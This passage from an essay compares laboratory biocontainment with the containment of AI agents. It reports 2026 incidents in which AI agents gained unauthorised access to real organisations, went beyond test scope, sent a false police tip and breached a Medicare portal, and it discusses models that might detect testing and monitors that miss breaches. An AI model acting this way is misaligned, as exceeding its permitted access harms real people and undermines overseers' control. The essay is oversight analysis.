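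None of the three appeals specifies who would decide whether its conditions have been met. He Jiankui showed what can happen when a builder is free to exempt himself from the conditions. Drug regulation is a better model, because a drug company must satisfy a regulator before it can sell a new drug, however confident the company is. A similar regulator for mirror life would have little to do for years, but one for AI would have work immediately and would need the power to stop a training run while its experts examined the evidence.

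Builders must also be able to produce that evidence without first creating what they are trying to justify. For mirror life, biologists can gather much of it by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins and studying how microbes respond to mirror sugars. Adamala and colleagues favour such research as long as nobody makes a mirror bacterium or its key precursors. Reassuring results would be evidence about the organism itself, because it would contain the same molecules that were tested.

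AI developers have no equally good substitute. They can test weaker models, but a more capable one may have abilities and aims that the weaker ones lacked, and may detect that it is being tested. Even years of good results might therefore not show that superintelligence would be safe. Supporters of a permanent ban could accept that. Those who want a moratorium should say in advance which results would be enough to end it, so that developers know what to aim for and the public can tell if somebody later lowers the standard.

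## Whether containment can be relied on in laboratories and for AI agents

People who create a dangerous organism or AI agent have to keep it from getting out. The biologists at Asilomar planned to use both physical containment, which puts barriers around an organism, and biological containment, which weakens the organism so that it can't survive outside them. Laboratories have half a century of experience with these methods. AI developers have much less experience with containment, and in 2026 agents acted outside several of the developers' test environments.

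### Barriers and weakened bacteria

NIH's 1976 guidelines described four grades of laboratory, and American laboratories now use four similar biosafety levels. Each level keeps the precautions of the one below it and adds others:

- Level 1 requires ordinary good practice. Staff wash their hands, disinfect surfaces and keep food away from the bench.
- Level 2 adds restricted entry, training for the particular microbe, and ventilated cabinets for work that might splash or create a mist.
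- Level 3 adds two sets of self-closing doors and air that flows inward from the corridor. Staff handle open samples only inside cabinets.
- Level 4 adds an isolated zone with its own filtered air and waste treatment. Staff wear sealed suits with a separate air supply, or reach into closed cabinets through built-in gloves.

These barriers work only while people maintain them. The journalist Alison Young describes a level 3 laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that had a duct-taped door and where the airflow reversed, blowing out into a clean corridor. She also notes that level 4 laboratories, which have more layers of engineering, are a small fraction of the world's biological laboratories. A good safety record at level 4 is therefore weak evidence about the laboratories where most people work.

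Roy Curtiss, who had stopped his own plasmid experiments during the moratorium, built the best-known weakened host, a strain of *E. coli* called χ1776. It could not make two substances it needed to grow, and bile in the gut would kill it. NIH wanted no more than about one such cell in 100 million to survive outside the laboratory. Even at that rate, roughly 10,000 bacteria could survive a spill of one litre of dense culture, which holds about a trillion.

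According to Grace, the weakened bacteria also proved hardier than biologists had believed, so they reduced the risk less than planned. The mistake did no known harm, because the experiments were much safer than people had feared.

Laboratory safety improved anyway. Rapid progress had attracted scientists who had never learned to handle microbes, and their habits shocked more experienced colleagues. The Asilomar rules forced the newcomers to learn. Berg and George Church both told Grace that better physical precautions were among the conference's most important results. Those precautions would have been useful even without recombinant DNA research, whereas weakened hosts were useful only if the new organisms were dangerous.

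### The record of accidents

In the summer of 2014 the public learned of three lapses at American federal laboratories within about a month:

- CDC staff moved anthrax bacteria that they thought they had killed into laboratories with weaker precautions. The agency first estimated that 75 employees might have come into contact with live bacteria.
- Workers found six vials labelled variola, the virus that causes smallpox, in an unlocked storage room on NIH's campus. Only two laboratories in the world are supposed to keep the virus. Tests found live virus in two of the vials.
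- A CDC laboratory accidentally mixed H5N1 into a sample of a milder bird flu and sent it to the Department of Agriculture. The laboratory learned of the mistake in May, but CDC's leaders did not hear about it for six weeks.

No one is known to have fallen ill. But CDC made these mistakes despite having expert staff and strict rules, and despite helping to inspect other organizations' laboratories.

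Stuart Blacksell and colleagues published the best recent review of laboratory infections in *The Lancet Microbe* in 2024. They searched journals and news reports from 2000 to 2021 and found 309 people who had caught an infection while working in a laboratory, eight of whom died. About half had the same kind of *Salmonella*, a common cause of food poisoning. They also counted 16 laboratory escapes of pathogens, including SARS, polio and anthrax.

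These figures are almost certainly too low, because Blacksell and colleagues could count only publicly reported cases. They call for a formal worldwide reporting system. Nobody knows how many people handled each microbe over those years, so the 309 infections cannot be turned into a rate. A laboratory that reports no accidents may also be less safe than one that reports five, if it has stopped looking for them.

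Scientists and governments still dispute whether COVID-19 spread to people from animals or from research in Wuhan. In 2025 an expert group advising the World Health Organization found that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied all the information it requested. The FBI has leaned toward a laboratory origin, as have the CIA and the US Department of Energy, both with low confidence. If these agencies are right, one escape did more harm than all other known laboratory accidents combined.

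GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* describes laboratory accidents as frequent but usually less serious than deliberate misuse. It also predicts that AI will bring more people into advanced biology, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories with little safety training. Even if each laboratory stayed as safe as it is now, more laboratories would mean more accidents.

### The chance of at least one escape

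Suppose a laboratory has a 1% chance of an escape each month, independent of what happened before. Over ten years, or 120 months,

P(at least one escape) = 1 − (1 − 0.01)¹²⁰ ≈ 70%.

If better precautions halve the monthly chance, the ten-year figure falls to about 45%.

The value of that result depends on how much harm an escape does. If each escape gives a few people a stomach ache, reducing the expected number in ten years from 1.2 to 0.6 halves the expected harm. Health officials can also bring more serious escapes under control. In 2004 the SARS virus infected researchers in Beijing and spread to their contacts, but officials traced and isolated people quickly enough to end the outbreak after nine cases and one death.

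An escape that ended civilisation would leave nobody to recover, so only the first would matter. Grace gives an example in which organisms escape about once a month. Precautions that halved the risk would halve the number of stomach aches if that were all the organisms caused, but would delay the end of civilisation by only about a month. Escapes are much rarer in the calculation above, but the chance of at least one over 50 years is still 95% with the better precautions, compared with 99.8% without them.

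Partial containment is still useful if people use the delay to develop a vaccine or decide to end the work, but it is a poor reason to continue the work indefinitely. To keep the chance of an irreversible escape below 1% over ten years, the laboratory would need a monthly risk of about one in 12,000, roughly 120 times lower than its starting risk. If 50 laboratories all met that standard, the chance of at least one escape would still be about 40%. Regulators therefore have to set the risk limit for the whole field and divide it among everyone who does the work.

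### Agents outside their test settings

AI developers also rely on two kinds of containment, and both failed in 2026. A sealed test environment limits what an agent can reach, much as laboratory walls do. Alignment training is more like weakening the host organism, because it is meant to make an agent harmless even where it could do damage.

OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July. That accident prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had not known about these cases before the search.

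The first search missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found it in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found the same four cases but no others as serious. This is fairly reassuring, although Claude did much of the reviewing and may have missed the same kind of case each time. Anthropic published these results on 9 September, about eight months after the fourth incident.

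In all four cases, a mistake in the setup had left the test connected to the internet, although Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no connection. Human error caused the containment failure, as it often does in biology. In a separate test of Claude Mythos 5, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

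A rate of about one in five is alarming, but customers should not expect the same rate, because the institute had switched off the security safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The test is better evidence about the agent's own restraint, which was not enough without the other barriers.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents both to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a critic's complaint that the company had earlier told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, then retreated from the letter. Amodei has conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better. The distinction between security failures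 and faults in the models matters because a company can quickly close an open connection, but nobody yet has a reliable way to remove a model's willingness to cause harm.

In October, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), reporting that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and accessed data without the required permission or payment. Some cases involved American government websites. Anthropic called the impact minimal, notified the agencies and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In July, Claude had used one form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

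OpenAI was also slow to disclose incidents. One of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

The known direct damage from these incidents was small, and both companies disclosed them voluntarily. But the delays were longer than the CDC's six-week delay in 2014, and an agent can do a lot in three months. Rare failures also add up over many tests. If Claude gained unauthorised access in three of 141,000 tests, a company running a million similar tests could expect about 21 cases.

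### What METR could check

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assesses these dangers and considers reversible and irreversible harms separately. For models used inside the company, it claims in both cases that safeguards are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe. By Grace's reasoning, irreversible harm calls for a much higher standard. Anthropic partly answers this objection by arguing that severely misaligned models are improbable, so the safeguards would rarely be needed.

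METR examined that argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

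If METR is right, Anthropic was relying on something like the weakened host bacteria that made recombinant DNA research safer. Biologists had no reason to make those bacteria hardier each year, but AI companies improve their models every few months, so they are steadily removing the main protection that METR found.

The October review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, though it removed nothing.

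METR's access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access, which the team used to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the removals mean readers have to trust METR's judgment on the points they would most want to check.

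METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the equivalent section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR has therefore been willing to criticise the company that gives it access, which counts in its favour.

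Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, still argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with ties that close might have to give up an audit. These objections are stronger against METR as a regulator than as a source of information, since a reviewer without power can still find and publish mistakes.

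### Rasmussen's complaint

The virologist Angela Rasmussen, who had accused people in AI of promoting imaginary bioweapons, responded to the incidents with satire. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026) retells them as if they had happened in virology. One laboratory's virus infects a competitor, and later the government of Australia. A rival admits its own leaks while boasting about how dangerous its viruses are. A fictional member of the public keeps asking why nobody regulates these people.

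She argues that virologists answer to their institutions and to local, federal and sometimes international authorities, while AI companies largely regulate themselves. She says virologists "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks". The comparison is strongest for the several dozen pathogens and toxins on the US government's select agent list, which includes anthrax and Ebola.

| | American laboratories with select agents | Other American laboratories | Leading AI developers |
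|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Immediately, for any theft, loss or release | To NIH, for accidents with engineered organisms at institutions it funds | Serious incidents in the EU, and certain critical incidents within 15 days in California |
| Outside inspection | Before registration and afterwards, sometimes without notice | Mostly by the institution's own safety committee | By the European Commission for models on its market, and otherwise mostly by consent |
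| Penalties | Loss of registration, large fines and prison for some offences | Loss of grants | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover in the EU, and up to $1 million per violation in California |

Rasmussen is right about the first column. A laboratory that lost a vial of anthrax would have to tell the government. But California's definition of a critical incident focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a developer might not have to report an agent that broke into a company and did little damage. The 15-day reporting period also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that doesn't search its records may never have to report it.

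Rasmussen's comparison is weaker for the rest of biology. A private laboratory working with an unlisted microbe may face few federal rules, and the gain-of-function policy still depends mainly on public money. European fines for AI companies can also be far larger than any an American laboratory would pay. Not all of her colleagues want strict government control. ASM's *Nearer the Bench Than the Beltway* reports that two former heads of high-containment laboratories, David Franz and James Le Duc, wanted to entrust safety to research leaders instead of government agents. AI executives could make the same argument, but Rasmussen's readers would probably not accept it from them.

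Strict rules did not prevent CDC's mistakes in 2014 either, but investigators could judge CDC against those rules. AI developers' incidents in 2026 mostly came to light because the companies chose to look for them and publish what they found.

### A record that would justify trust

An AI developer that wanted outsiders to trust its containment could start by counting near misses as well as breaches. GovAI proposes a central register of both for biological work that uses AI, and a similar register for agents would let companies learn from one another sooner. Each entry would need the dates when the event happened, was discovered and was disclosed. Developers would also have to publish how many tests they ran, since four breaches in a thousand tests would be much worse than four in a million.

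Outsiders would then need to know what share of breaches the developer's monitors miss. Evaluators could estimate this by planting harmless imitation breaches in the records without telling the monitoring staff. If the monitors caught 60 of 100 planted breaches, a report of 12 real ones would suggest that about 20 had occurred. Anthropic's first search found three of the four serious cases now known, but four cases are too few to estimate a rate. Evaluators would also need the right to publish the results without the developer's permission, and a regulator would need the power to stop the tests if the results were bad.

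Even a perfect record proves less than people might expect. If a system runs for n months without an escape, and someone would have noticed one, statisticians can be 95% confident only that

monthly chance of escape < about 3/n.

After ten years without a detected escape, the monthly risk could therefore still be as high as 2.5%. To show that the risk was below one in 12,000, the level in the earlier example, a developer would need 36,000 months without a detected escape, or ten years at 300 identical sites. If monitors missed half of all escapes, the developer would need twice as many months.

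AI developers can run thousands of tests in a day, so they can collect evidence much faster than biologists. But the evidence applies only to the model and conditions they tested, and it is weaker if the model could tell it was being tested. Developers could still use such tests to earn trust in an agent whose mistakes people can notice and repair. If an agent could do permanent damage after one escape, the tests would have to resemble real use closely enough to be convincing while still preventing the agent from doing that damage.
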